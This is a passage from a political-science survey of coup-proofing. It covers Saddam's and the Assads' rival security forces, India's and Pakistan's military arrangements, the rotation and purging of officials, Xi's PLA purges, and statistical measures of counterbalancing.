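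### Iraq

The Baath party took power in Iraq in 1968 with a single security chief, Nazim Kzar, who nearly overthrew the government in June 1973. Quinlivan writes that the plot was poorly organized and had little political support, but came close to succeeding because no rival agency was watching Kzar, whose job was to catch plotters. The regime then created more security agencies and kept reshuffling them.

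The Iraqi regime also raised two parallel forces. The Popular Army, a party militia, may have reached 650,000 men during the war with Iran, but it had little training and few heavy weapons. The Republican Guard, a small force in the capital, was a much better counterweight. Saddam restaffed it with party members and men from his home town, Tikrit. When the war began in 1980, the Guard was at most a large brigade, and the regime kept it out of the invasion. When the Guard later went to the front, one unit returned to Baghdad to protect the government.

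As the war went badly, the Guard became a second army, good enough to lead offensives and less closely tied to Saddam's family. It had seven brigades by 1986. In March 1987 Saddam and his commanders discussed the possibility of defeat and decided to expand it, and it soon had 28. There were far too few Tikritis for a force of that size, so it took in students and skilled soldiers from many communities. In 1990 the Guard invaded Kuwait, and the army's chief of staff later said it had done so without his knowledge.

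After Iraq's defeat in 1991, revolts spread through the south and the Kurdish north, but Baghdad stayed quiet. Saddam had kept at least two Republican Guard brigades there, and the police stayed at their posts. Many residents also owed their jobs to the regime, which controlled the food supply, so we can't tell from the calm how much the troops mattered.

Republican Guard officers then attempted several coups themselves, according to The Moscow Times. Saddam purged the Guard's leaders and picked its most loyal soldiers for a new unit, the Special Republican Guard, whose job included protecting him from the regular Republican Guard. The Federation of American Scientists' profile *Special Republican Guard (SRG)* describes a force of 13 battalions that guarded the palaces, escorted Saddam and recruited from clans and areas known for their loyalty.

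Even this smaller force was too big for Saddam's own tribe to fill. The tribe made up about 0.1 percent of Iraq's population of about 22 million. If 13.9 percent of its members were men aged 20 to 39, it had roughly 3,000 such men, enough to fill two of the battalions. Each time Saddam enlarged a trusted force, he brought in people he had less reason to trust, so he appointed others to watch them.

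The fullest account of who watched whom is *Iraq's Security Services*, by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for Saddam's weapons after the invasion. The Special Security Organization, with more than 5,500 staff, was at the centre of the system.

| Force or agency | Main job | Who watched it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular army | Defending the borders | The Military Security Service, with about 5,000 people |
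| Republican Guard | Protecting the regime and leading offensives | Special Security officers in units down to battalion level |
| Special Republican Guard | Protecting the palaces and the president | A separate department of Special Security |
| The main intelligence services | Spying at home and abroad | Officers from Saddam's personal guard staff, reporting to Special Security |
| Special Security | Finding threats to Saddam | Its own Security Branch, whose head could see Saddam almost at any time |
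| Saddam's bodyguards | Staying beside him | Special Security, which also chose them |

Before 1991, the officers whom Special Security placed in the Republican Guard looked mainly for foreign spies. After the defeat, they concentrated on the Guard's own commanders. These security officers did not answer to the commanders, and one assigned to a battalion could bypass brigade and division and report straight to the head of Guard security. A division commander considering treason therefore couldn't find out what the security officers in his battalions were reporting by asking the one on his own staff.

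Special Security knew about all the operations of the Iraqi Intelligence Service, but the Intelligence Service knew nothing about Special Security's operations. Troop movements in the capital needed approval. FAS's *National Security Council* describes an operations room in the presidential palace that controlled the movements of several rapid-intervention and security units in Baghdad according to a daily schedule.

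These arrangements looked highly divided at lower levels but much less so at the top. Saddam's younger son, Qusay, became head of Special Security when he was about 24. From 1995 he also supervised both guards, so the forces and the people watching them answered to him. He ran the operations room too. Nearly all the rival intelligence services' reports went through one presidential secretary, who decided what Saddam should see. If either man had turned against Saddam, several safeguards would have failed together.

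Saddam seems to have understood the danger of relying on relatives. A cousin of his son Qusay headed the Security Branch within Special Security, and the Iraq Survey Group describes the branch as Saddam's means of monitoring Qusay's inner circle. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel had once overseen Special Security, the Republican Guard and the Special Republican Guard, but he no longer held those posts when he fled the country in 1995. If he had broken with Saddam in the late 1980s, he would have commanded the men guarding the palace.

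Iraqi generals told American interviewers after the invasion that Saddam chose commanders of the Special Republican Guard for "nepotism, stupidity, and cowardice", according to the Washington Institute. The generals had a defeat to explain and may have wanted to insult a rival. But their account is compatible with McMahon and Slantchev's finding that Saddam kept most of his able wartime commanders. He may have wanted talented commanders in the field army but an officer less able to threaten him in charge of the troops nearest to him.

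Much of what is known about these agencies comes from prisoners who played down their own part and blamed people who were dead or abroad, though captured documents supported much of their testimony. This evidence gives a convincing picture of Saddam's motives and the order in which he added each force. It can't show which layer kept him in power, because he added new layers without removing the old ones. Some may have been useless, even though no coup succeeded before the invasion ended his rule.

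### Syria

Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, by Quinlivan's count. French colonial rulers had filled the officer corps with minorities, among them Alawites, Druzes and Ismailis, and after independence these groups allied with and then purged one another. Hafez al-Assad, an Alawite general, won the last of these struggles and took power in November 1970.

Assad gave his brother Rifaat command of a parallel force, the Defence Companies, which guarded airfields and key government buildings in and around Damascus. By 1982 they had grown to four brigades and had priority for new Soviet tanks. Other trusted forces also protected the president. Ali Haydar, who had special ties to Assad, led the Special Forces, and Adnan Makhlouf led the Republican Guard. The regular army's 3rd Armoured Division was stationed near the capital under officers close to Assad. Several intelligence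 services spied on everyone, and only three or four security chiefs were allowed to telephone the president.

Alawites, the president's own community, held the key posts in most of these forces. They made up about 12 percent of Syrians, a far larger recruiting base than Saddam's tribe, so the president could staff several rival units with them. The units had separate commanders, but if Alawites lost faith in the Assads, all of the units would be affected.

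In November 1983 Assad fell seriously ill. Rifaat began behaving like his successor, and his supporters covered public places with his portrait. Abdul Halim Khaddam, then foreign minister, recalls in *When Hafez al-Assad fell ill, Rifaat acted as a "legitimate heir"* that most officers pledged allegiance to Rifaat. Khaddam and his allies responded by telling officers that the president was well. They also had anti-tank weapons smuggled from units outside Damascus to the Republican Guard and Military Intelligence.

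Khaddam helped organize the resistance and may exaggerate his own importance. Al Majalla's *Rifaat Assad's death in exile is justice denied* also describes the generals' shifting allegiances and the secret arming of the Guard. The officers' behaviour fits Singh's view of coups well. Many had apparently backed Rifaat because they thought his brother was dying, so news of the president's recovery could change whom they supported without changing their opinion of either man.

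On 26 February 1984 the Special Forces and the Republican Guard deployed in Damascus. For more than a month they faced the Defence Companies in what Quinlivan calls a test of wills. Country Studies' *1982–1987 Political Developments* reports that there were skirmishes and that soldiers fired shots near the presidential palace. Religious leaders of the Murshidiyya, an Alawite sect, reportedly ordered their followers to leave Rifaat's force. On 30 March Rifaat sent his troops into the city. New Lines Magazine reports that he had told them to seize power, but the brothers met face to face and Rifaat backed down.

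This is probably the best single example of counterbalancing. Rifaat had more troops in Damascus than anyone else, they obeyed him, and he had an opportunity to use them. But other commanders had tanks nearby, did not answer to him and were prepared to fight. A counterweight had also created the crisis, because Assad had built the Defence Companies to protect himself from the army and then needed part of the army to stop them.

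The outcome also depended on luck. No other single unit could be confident of beating four brigades, so the loyal commanders had to combine, and Assad brought them together. If he had died that winter, the Special Forces, the Republican Guard and the 3rd Division would have had no president to rally around. They might have fought Rifaat anyway, fought one another, or accepted him. The case shows that divided forces can block a bid for power while the ruler is alive to direct them, but it offers little evidence about what happens after he dies.

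Assad then weakened every contender. In May he sent a planeload of senior officers, including Rifaat, to Moscow, where they had to wait for permission to return. The Christian Science Monitor's *Syrian exile is back, but. . . not as before* lists Haydar among the exiles, although his Special Forces had defended the president. Assad turned the core of the Defence Companies into an ordinary army division on ordinary pay and moved some of the men to other guard units. In later decades the Republican Guard and the 4th Division overshadowed the Special Forces too, according to New Lines Magazine.

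Assad's son Bashar inherited the presidency in 2000. Most of his forces stayed with him after the 2011 uprising, but by 2024 he depended heavily on help from Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. On 27 November 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked near Aleppo. They took the city within days and Hama on 5 December. On 8 December they entered Damascus almost unopposed, and Bashar fled to Russia. Neither the Republican Guard nor the 4th Division, which his brother Maher commanded, made a serious stand in the capital. Their father had also put a brother in command of an elite force, an arrangement that went wrong in 1984.

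Several things had weakened all the units at once. Soldiers' pay had become almost worthless, and Assad promised a 50 percent rise only four days before he fled. Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly damaged Hezbollah. Once Aleppo had fallen, a soldier near Damascus also had good reason to think nobody else would fight. It is hard to tell from histories of those eleven days how much poverty, the loss of allies and the expectation of defeat each contributed, but any of them could affect a dozen rival units as easily as one.

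The Assads had prevented a successful coup for 54 years by making it hard for officers to act together. When the government needed its forces to fight for it, most soldiers made the same choice despite that difficulty and went home. This was the third choice in Paine's model, in which soldiers neither defend the ruler nor seize power.

### India and Pakistan

India has used several of the same devices under elected governments. Its army came out of the same colonial force as Pakistan's, but Pakistan had coups in 1958, 1977 and 1999, as LSE recounts, while India has had none. Steven Wilkinson, a political scientist at Yale, tries to explain the difference in *Army and Nation* (2015).

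British India had a commander-in-chief who had authority over all the armed services and sat in the government. At independence in 1947, India gave the army, navy and air force separate chiefs, all under a civilian defence minister. Jawaharlal Nehru, the first prime minister, even moved into the commander-in-chief's house in Delhi. For more than seventy years no officer stood above all three chiefs. In 2020, when its governments had less reason to worry about a coup, India created a chief of defence staff to coordinate them.

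India also has large paramilitary forces that the Home Ministry controls. The Central Reserve Police Force deals mostly with internal unrest, and the Border Security Force, founded in 1965, patrols the frontiers with Pakistan and Bangladesh. Together with smaller paramilitary forces, they have close to a million members. They could not defeat the army, which has the tanks and artillery, but they let the government handle most riots and insurgencies without asking generals to run cities. Civilian intelligence officers also watched senior commanders in the early decades after independence.

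India's army chiefs didn't stay long. Ayub Khan became head of Pakistan's army in January 1951 and still held the post when he took power in October 1958. India had four army chiefs in the same period. After the first, K. M. Cariappa, retired, the government sent him to Australia as high commissioner, which also kept a popular general far from Delhi.

When recruiting for the Indian army, the British preferred so-called martial classes, groups they thought made good soldiers, such as Sikhs and Punjabi Muslims. India's leaders promised in 1949 to recruit more widely. But in a review of Wilkinson's book, IDSA, an Indian defence institute, reports his central finding that the army still draws most of its soldiers from the regions and groups that supplied it under the British, contrary to what many people believe.

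India's army still ended up with a better balance of groups than Pakistan's, mainly because of how the British divided the country. Bommakanti (2018) quotes Wilkinson's point that Pakistan joined the areas with the most soldiers, West Punjab and the North-West Frontier, to populous East Bengal, which had the fewest. Punjabis made up a large majority of Pakistan's army. No single group had such a majority in India's army, although many regiments recruited from only one or two communities.

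Balanced recruitment helped India contain a mutiny in June 1984. After the army stormed the Golden Temple in Amritsar, the holiest Sikh shrine, to remove armed militants, soldiers in several mostly Sikh units mutinied. Some killed their commander and set off for Amritsar. Many Sikh soldiers were angry about the attack, but the rest of the army wasn't, and other troops stopped the mutineers. If Sikhs had supplied most of the army, as Punjabis did in Pakistan, the mutiny would have been much harder to contain. It wasn't a coup attempt, so it can't show that balanced recruitment prevented one.

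Wilkinson thinks these devices were one of three causes that worked together, according to *At arm's length*, a review of his book. India inherited a better economic, strategic and military position than Pakistan. The Congress party had deep roots across the country, while the Muslim League in Pakistan did not. The government also took deliberate steps to coup-proof the army in the first decade of independence, creating new command structures and paying close attention to promotions and tenures. LSE adds that many Congress leaders distrusted the armed forces because they had suffered at their hands before independence, which is good evidence of a motive.

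Dawn's *Two nations, two armies*, a review from Pakistan, puts more weight on that country's politics. Conflict between its eastern and western wings, along with incompetence and infighting among politicians, helped the army take power. The causes therefore seem hard to separate, since a strong party has other support and can retire generals on time, while a weak one may need their help too much to do so. Comparing only two countries that differ in all three respects can't show how much of India's record is due to separate chiefs and short tenures.

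Pakistan shows that a counterweight can fail to protect an elected government. In the 1970s Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto created the Federal Security Force, partly to depend less on the army, and used it against his political opponents. The force did not protect him when General Zia-ul-Haq seized power in 1977. Zia disbanded it, as the commitment problem predicts, and its former director testified against Bhutto in the trial that led to his execution. Pakistan's older paramilitary forces, the Rangers and the Frontier Corps, formally answer to the interior ministry, but army officers command them and would still be in command during a coup.

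### Who controls the pieces

Despite these differences, India's prime ministers and Saddam Hussein all stood above the defence ministry, the police forces and the intelligence agencies, and no officer below them could order all of these to act. In both systems, this separation left a general with too few troops who would follow him in a coup.

The countries differ in how their leaders can lose office. An Indian prime minister leaves after losing an election, a vote in parliament or the support of the party, and the same separate forces then obey and protect the lawful successor. In Iraq nobody could remove Saddam without using force, so the measures that protected the government from soldiers also protected him from everyone else. Saudi Arabia before 2015 was in between. Its princes did not answer to voters, but each controlled forces that the others had to take into account, and in 1964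 senior princes replaced the king. The crown prince ended that check when he took over the last of those forces.

This difference probably also affects soldiers' loyalty. An Indian officer who despises the government can expect another one within a few years, so he has less to gain from a coup. An Iraqi officer could expect Saddam to rule until he died and his sons to succeed him. Courts, parliament and the press help if they can ensure that the government can still be replaced lawfully. Judges can rule against the government, members of parliament can question ministers about how they use the police, and newspapers can report what officials want to hide. This works only if the people who run these institutions don't owe their positions to whoever commands the troops.

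In June 1975 an Indian court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of breaking electoral law and annulled her election to parliament. Two weeks later her government declared an emergency. It censored newspapers, jailed opposition leaders, and over the next 21 months detained more than 100,000 people without trial. Parliament, where her party had a large majority, approved the emergency. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that detainees could not challenge their imprisonment during the emergency.

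Dividing the security forces prevented none of this. The police could make the arrests, so the government did not need the army's help. The army stayed in its barracks, as it had learned to do under nearly thirty years of civilian control. The measures that made a military coup unlikely did not protect against an elected leader abusing emergency powers, which is the danger Grewal describes in self-coups.

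The emergency ended because Gandhi called an election for March 1977, apparently expecting to win. She lost her own seat and resigned, and the army, the police and the intelligence services served the government her opponents formed. Neither Saddam nor the Assads ever gave their forces occasion to serve an elected opponent. But Gandhi chose to hold the vote, and it is unclear who would have made her leave if she had kept postponing it.

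## Personnel records on rotation, purges and political officers

Personnel records can help show whether cases such as India's short-serving army chiefs are typical. A researcher who lists every appointment in an army or government over several decades can see how often the ruler moved people, and whom he promoted or removed and when, including in uneventful years. But the records rarely include his reasons.

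### Moving officials around

In December 1960 the Imperial Guard of Ethiopia, the emperor's counterweight to the regular army, seized power while Haile Selassie was visiting Brazil. The plotters made the crown prince read a radio statement accepting the throne, according to BlackPast, a reference site on Black history. The regular army stayed loyal to the emperor and defeated the Guard within days.

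The emperor knew who had led the coup, but not which other officials had sympathized with it. *What Happens When Coups Fail?* (Woldense 2022) uses 34 years of appointments to middle and high posts to study how he responded. After the coup, he brought officials from the periphery into the centre of the regime in a way he never did before or afterwards. Woldense argues that he was diluting an opposition he could not identify. If three of a ministry's ten senior officials are secretly disloyal, adding ten loyal outsiders cuts the disloyal share from 30 percent to 15 without anyone having to identify the three.

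The timing supports this explanation, but the emperor also had vacancies to fill, whatever he thought of the survivors, because the plotters had shot about fifteen of the dignitaries they were holding hostage. Those deaths might explain why he made so many appointments, but they explain less well why he looked to the periphery for appointees.

Rulers also move people in calmer times. Baturo and Olar (2026), in *Reshuffles or Dismissals?*, followed 25,745 officials, mostly ministers, under autocrats in 109 countries from 1967 to 2020. They compared each year's cabinet with the previous one, counting ministers as dismissed if they had left for good and as reshuffled if they had changed posts or returned after an absence. Rulers who lasted more than ten years dismissed 18 percent of their ministers in an average year and reshuffled 20 percent. Rulers who fell sooner reshuffled nearly as large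 a share but dismissed 32 percent.

Baturo and Olar then adjusted for the economy, the type of regime, protests and failed coups. They estimate that a ruler's yearly risk of losing office rises from 6.5 percent at the lowest rate of dismissals to 23.5 percent at the highest. The risk falls from 12 percent at the lowest rate of reshuffles to 4 percent at the highest. They reason that a minister who expects another post has something to lose by plotting, and one who never stays in a post for long can't build a following. Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus had eight heads of the security police between 1994 and 2020, and only one retired. The others became ambassadors, managers of state companies or senior security officials.

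They also found that dismissals were associated with more coup attempts, but reshuffles had no clear effect on attempts, which weakens the case for rotation as coup-proofing. Rulers who rotate their ministers may last longer because the ministers stand by them during mass protests, as Lukashenko's did in 2020. Most ministers command no troops, so these findings might not apply to generals.

It's also possible that secure rulers can safely keep people on. Baturo and Olar tested for this in several ways. If reshuffling works by keeping ministers loyal, for example, it shouldn't predict a ruler's death from natural causes, and they found that it doesn't. They accept that observational data can't prove that reshuffling keeps rulers in power.

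Their coding shows how hard it is to tell what a transfer means. Nguza Karl-i-Bond, the foreign minister of Zaire, was under sentence of death in 1977 and was foreign minister again in 1979, so they count his absence as a reshuffle. A minister who retires because of old age usually counts as dismissed, since they don't have full data on ages. Treating people like Karl-i-Bond as dismissed doesn't change their main findings, but recoding can't show why a ruler moved someone. A ruler may move a general because he fears him, needs him for a harder job, or has a nephew who wants the post, and the order will look the same. Researchers have to infer the reason from the timing, as Woldense does, or from who gets the job next.

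### What rotation costs

Mobutu Sese Seko, Zaire's ruler, appointed eight regional commissioners in January 1967 and replaced five of them in August. Seven months is barely enough time for a commissioner to learn which local officials are honest. Baturo and Olar acknowledge that reshuffling destroys this kind of knowledge, and that a ruler may deliberately move people out of jobs they do well.

In an army, rotation also breaks commanders' ties with their troops. If those ties take six months to form, a commander who moves every two years spends a quarter of his time getting to know his unit, and one who moves every year spends half. The ruler can't avoid this loss with a better rotation schedule, because the trust that would lead soldiers to follow a colonel's illegal order also leads them to follow dangerous legal ones.

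Rotation may even help some plotters. It weakens each officer's hold on his own troops but introduces him to people in other units that a plot would need. A colonel who has served in five divisions has friends in more units than one who has spent twenty years in the same division. Political scientists take shared postings seriously as a source of personal ties, and the best study of promotion in China's army relies on them.

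### Whom China's leaders promoted

China's People's Liberation Army, or PLA, belongs to the Communist Party, not the state. For *How the Party Commands the Gun*, Mattingly (2022) collected the career records of 1,231 senior officers, covering more than 10,000 appointments. Most of his analysis covers the 674 who served at the level of deputy commander of a military region or above between 1978 and 2019.

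Loyalty is hard to observe, so Mattingly looked for career ties to any of the period's four top leaders: Deng Xiaoping, Jiang Zemin, Hu Jintao and Xi Jinping. He counted an officer as tied to a leader if the officer had served in a military region or district while the future leader held a party or defence-mobilization post there. His measures of competence were a degree from a college or military academy and combat experience since 1949.

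Xi's early career shows how a posting could produce such a tie. In 2000 he was governor of Fujian province, which had pledged to halve its government workforce. Xi publicly promised military leaders that the cuts would spare the province's defence forces. In those years he would have met Wang Jiaocheng, a deputy chief of staff in the region, at regular meetings. As national leader, Xi gave Wang command of a different military region and a seat on the party's Central Committee, a body of about 200 people that helps choose the top leadership.

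The table gives Mattingly's estimates of how many percentage points each characteristic added to an officer's chances, with age, background and other characteristics held constant.

| Characteristic | Seat on the Central Committee | Promotion to commander or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Career tie to a top leader | 15 | 17 |
| College or academy training | 9 | 9 |
| Combat experience | 24 | 21 |
| Service as a political commissar | 11 | 13 |

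Mattingly emphasizes the career tie, which nearly doubles an officer's chances before these adjustments. But combat experience counts for more than the tie in both columns, so these figures don't suggest that China's leaders were sacrificing ability for loyalty. The tie is also ambiguous, because a leader who has worked with an officer knows both whether he can be trusted and whether he is any good. The data cover only officers who got near the top, so they leave out anyone the party sidelined as a colonel.

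The balance between political ties and combat experience shifted with the threats China's leaders faced. Mattingly identifies two periods of domestic threat: the splits and protests of 1987 and 1989, and the fall of Bo Xilai, a prominent politician, in 2012. Around these periods, the share of generals on the Central Committee with ties to a top leader rose from 21 percent to 39 percent. In the late 1990s, a series of military incidents around Taiwan raised tensions with the United States. The share of these generals with combat experience then rose from 6 percent to 23 percent, and ties counted for less.

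This pattern is consistent with rulers promoting officers for loyalty when they fear rivals and for competence when they fear war, but it rests on very few episodes, and other things changed at the same time. Xi took over the party in 2012 and might have promoted people he knew even without an unusual threat. Men who had fought Vietnam as junior officers in 1979 were reaching the age at which officers become generals around the time of the Taiwan tensions. Mattingly's statistical controls for age and decade apply to individual promotions over the whole period, and they can't fully separate a leader's response to danger from the ageing of one generation of veterans.

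### Why rulers purge when they are strong

A ruler who fears a coup has the most reason to remove dangerous officers but is in the worst position to do it, because they can strike before they lose their posts. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country. Officers refused to obey the replacement and arrested both him and Sharif within 17 hours. In July 2023 the president of Niger, Mohamed Bazoum, decided to dismiss the head of his presidential guard, who overthrew him two days later.

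Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, uses a model with two periods to work out when a purge is safe. Let *p*₁ be the officers' chance of success if they attempt a coup now, and *p*₂ their chance later if the ruler leaves them alone. The ruler chooses how severe a purge to carry out, *c*, which reduces their later chance to *p*₂/(1 + *c*). The purge takes time to work, because dismissed officers still have followers and their replacements do not yet control anybody. The officers therefore put up with it only if

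*p*₁ ≤ *p*₂/(1 + *c*).

Suppose a coup would have a 20 percent chance of success now and a 50 percent chance later. The ruler can raise *c* to 1.5, which cuts the later chance to 20 percent, and the officers gain nothing by striking at once. If he raises *c* further, they will strike. If their chance is already 50 percent now, even a mild purge provokes a coup.

The ruler gains because he can keep weaker officers content with a smaller share of the state's resources. If seizing power is worth 0.8 to the officers, then without a purge he would later have to give them 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40 of the state's resources, to prevent a coup. After a purge he has to give them only 0.16. He will therefore purge them if doing so loses him less than the difference, 0.24. In this model the best time to purge is when officers are temporarily weak and likely to recover.

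Sudduth argues that a ruler who has just taken power in a coup can remove even the people who put him there, because few officers are willing to join another coup so soon. Sudduth used news reports to record when 438 authoritarian leaders in 111 countries dismissed, replaced or demoted officers between 1969 and 2003. The results strongly support this prediction.

It is less clear whether fear explains the purges. Other scholars think a ruler who has just taken power in a coup is in unusual danger, because the people around him have recently shown that they can overthrow a government. These scholars would predict the same purges. Settling the question would require knowing how likely a second coup was at the time of each purge, which Sudduth has to infer from how the ruler came to power.

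Other work on purges partly fits the argument. Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, find that dictators are more likely to purge first-generation elites, who have the power to bargain with the ruler and useful connections to others. A ruler would want to remove such people, but attacking them at the wrong time would be rash. Timoneda and colleagues argue that a failed coup gives a ruler an unusual chance to concentrate power, but that failed assassinations and the outbreak of civil wars do not. Baturo and Olar find that dismissals harm the ruler's survival except after a failed coup.

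If rulers mostly purge when it is safe, as Sudduth's theory holds, a simple comparison of rulers who purge with those who don't should understate the danger of purges, because the rulers in most danger hold back. Baturo and Olar still estimate that dismissals raise the chance of a coup attempt by about 4.5 percentage points. This is only a rough check on the theory, because the dismissals they count include many ministers who posed no threat.

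### Political officers inside units

A ruler who can't safely remove a commander can put a political officer beside him. The PLA has political officers, called commissars, from the highest level down to individual units.

Matthews (2022), in *Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town*, compared dictatorships with and without political officers between 1950 and 2010. He found that political officers were very effective at preventing coup attempts but not especially effective at defeating attempts that had already begun. This is because they are scattered through the army, one or a few to a unit, and report upwards rather than to one another, so they are well placed to overhear a plot but not to fight a battalion. A presidential guard can fight plotters, but it lives apart from them and may not notice what they are planning.

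Matthews cannot observe the plots that political officers stopped, so he infers detection from the lack of attempts, which could also mean that officers in such armies were more content. Selection may also partly explain the weak results against coups under way. If political officers catch the careless plotters, careful ones will lead the coups that go ahead, and those coups should be harder to defeat.

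Mozambique introduced political officers in 1978, three years after a failed coup, and had no further coup attempt for more than forty years, despite a terrible civil war. But the same party ruled throughout, and the army had begun as that party's force in the war of independence. Matthews's book project, *Comrade-Soldiers*, treats political officers and party cells (groups of party members inside military units) as parts of a wider attempt to merge the party with the army.

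Political officers protect a ruler only while he controls the party they report to. In Grenada, one of the book's cases, most of the ruling party's central committee turned against the prime minister, Maurice Bishop, in October 1983. The army sided with the committee, and soldiers executed Bishop.

### The Chinese purges since 2023

Xi has carried out the largest recent purge of an army that has political officers at every level. A Pentagon report to Congress listed 43 generals and admirals purged since July 2023. Of these, 29 were senior operational commanders, according to War on the Rocks, an American website on military affairs. They included two former heads of the Eastern Theater Command, which would lead an attack on Taiwan.

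The purge then reached the top of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA. In October 2025 the authorities expelled He Weidong, one of its vice-chairmen, and Miao Hua, who had run the army's political work. In January 2026 they announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. Of the seven men appointed to the commission in 2022, only Xi and Zhang Shengmin had escaped the purge. War on the Rocks points out that managing the purges had been one of Zhang Shengmin's main jobs in recent years.

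Corruption in the PLA is real, and it is the usual official explanation for the removals. But if many officers have paid bribes or bought promotions, Xi could have removed almost any of them on those grounds, so corruption doesn't explain why he chose these officers.

Other analysts think Xi is concerned with loyalty. Lim (2024) traces his changes to the PLA to a desire for more personal control over it. These changes began well before 2023. Xi had already broken up the army's powerful general departments, replaced the military regions and pursued two former vice-chairmen for corruption. The fall of He and Miao complicates this reading. Both had served in Fujian when Xi was an official there, so Mattingly's measure implies that they should have been among his safest appointments. Either the tie was a poor guide to loyalty, or Xi came to distrust men who had built their own followings under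 his protection. In *The Decline of Factions in the PLA*, which covers more than 12,000 appointments, Mattingly describes factions as losing importance in Xi's army.

Xi may also have doubted that the PLA was ready to fight. Some of the first officers purged had run the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, or had handled weapons purchases, and corruption in those jobs could leave the military with equipment that doesn't work. But removing experienced commanders can also weaken readiness. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026), published by the US Marine Corps University, predicts that the purge will make it harder for the high command to function and to direct large joint operations, but will have little effect on units further down. It does not reach a conclusion about the cause of the purge.

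These explanations overlap. A general who sold promotions would have filled his command with people who owed him favours and were not necessarily good soldiers, so Xi could have thought him corrupt, disloyal and bad for readiness.

Analysts also disagree about what the purge implies for Xi's position. According to some rumours, he was losing power. China Leadership Monitor calls military decision-making in China "the ultimate black box" but concludes from appointments, reorganizations and public appearances that he has largely secured control of the PLA, within limits that he has accepted. Sudduth's theory implies that a ruler who removes this many generals without visible resistance was probably safe when he started. But this inference relies on hindsight, since people would have concluded the opposite if the generals had struck back.

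Comparing the officers Xi removed with those who had taken similar bribes or had similar connections but kept their posts might show why he removed some and not others. The party does not publish the files on either group.

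## Cross-national statistics on counterbalancing and coups

Coup attempts and their results are much harder to hide than Xi's reasons for removing one general and keeping another. Researchers can therefore compare many countries over many years to see whether rulers who divide their forces face fewer coup attempts, and whether those attempts fail more often. The answers to these two questions differ, and both depend on a numerical measure of how divided a country's forces are. Studies disagree partly because they use different measures.

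### Measuring division

A plain count of armed organizations is misleading. A country with an army of 100,000 and a palace guard of 500 would look as divided as one with two armies of 50,000. The effective number of forces avoids this by taking size into account. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are each force's share of all the troops, then

effective number = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …).

Suppose four forces have 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent of a country's troops. The squares of those shares are 0.36, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.42. Dividing 1 by 0.42 gives a score of about 2.4, so the four forces count as little more than two. Four equal forces would score 4, and a single army scores 1. Political scientists count the parties in a parliament the same way.

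Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt compiled these scores for 1970 to 1999 from the *Military Balance*, a yearly survey of the world's armed forces. They included only forces that can fight on the ground, such as marines but not maritime police, according to Powell's doctoral dissertation, *Coups and Conflict* (2012).

Powell's comparison of Togo and Kenya shows how much a counterweight's strength can matter. Togo had a gendarmerie of 750 and an army more than ten times that size. Kenya's General Service Unit was a quarter the size of the army, and some observers thought it could crush the army on its own. If these were each country's only ground forces, Togo would score about 1.2 and Kenya about 1.5. The scores differ little, even though Togo's gendarmerie could hardly slow a coup and Kenya's unit might defeat one.

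The formula also leaves out where a force is and who commands it. A guard with 5 percent of the troops raises the score only from 1 to 1.1, even if it is the only force near the palace. India's Border Security Force raises India's score, although it mainly guards distant frontiers. Pakistan's Rangers and Frontier Corps add to Pakistan's score, although army officers command them.

These problems are smaller in De Bruin's data. *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin 2021) presents the State Security Forces dataset, which covers 110 countries from 1960 to 2010 and records who supervises each force, how it recruits, what equipment it has and where it is deployed. De Bruin explains in *6+1 Questions* (2021) that she used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources, and that the details recorded for each force let her identify those that could oppose the military. For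 example, the data can be used to distinguish a frontier police force from a guard of the same size in the capital. The records are less helpful when the formal arrangements are misleading, as in Iraq, where several forces with separate commanders all answered to Qusay Hussein.

The older data also have gaps. In its early years the *Military Balance* covered only countries with at least 5,000 troops, which left out many African states at a time when coups were common there. Powell filled some of the gaps from other publications. He reports that Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer interpolated three-quarters of the values in an earlier measure, estimating missing values from those around them.

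*Coup-proofing: latent concept and measurement* (Jin 2024) treats coup-proofing as something that can't be observed directly, and uses a statistical model to estimate its level in 76 countries from several signs, including the number of security forces, civilian control of cabinet posts, purges and cuts in military spending. The model allows for rulers who use many methods at once, but it can't show which method works. It also counts cuts in military spending as a sign of coup-proofing, while Powell counts generous spending as a form of it, so two studies can both find that coup-proofing works and yet support opposite military budgets.

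### Whether division deters attempts

Belkin and Schofer (2003) measured a country's underlying coup risk using the strength of its civil society, the legitimacy of its government and its history of coups. In data on 144 countries from 1960 to 2000, higher risk on this measure strongly predicted coups. Belkin and Schofer did not test whether counterbalancing prevents coups, though later writers often cite them in discussions of it.

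They kept this risk separate from what rulers do about it, because coups may be rare in high-risk countries as well as low-risk ones. Denmark has had no recent coups because hardly anyone there would support one. Syria was one of the most coup-prone countries in the world before the Assads took power, but it had no coups under them. A researcher who only counted coups would group the two countries together and miss whatever the Assads' precautions achieved.

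Powell ran one of the first worldwide tests of counterbalancing itself, using yearly data on 151 countries from the early 1960s to 2008. He used three measures: the effective number of forces, the paramilitaries' share of all troops, and Belkin and Schofer's measure, which combines the numbers of organizations and troops. None had a detectable effect on coup attempts, and the estimate for the effective number of forces was almost exactly zero.

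Spending per soldier seemed to matter more. The yearly chance of a coup attempt fell from 3.3 percent for a country at the 20th percentile of spending to 1.9 percent for one at the 80th. This is only a correlation, since countries that can pay their soldiers well differ in many other ways, but Powell did control for national income and economic growth.

Böhmelt and Pilster suspected that Powell had found no effect because he tested only for a straight-line relationship. *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* (Böhmelt and Pilster 2015) argues that the risk of a coup falls as a country goes from one force towards two equally strong ones, then rises again as more forces are added. If the yearly risk were 5 percent with one force, 3 percent with two and 5 percent with three, the best straight line through those points would be flat. Their data for 1975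 to 1999 supported this U-shaped pattern for coup attempts.

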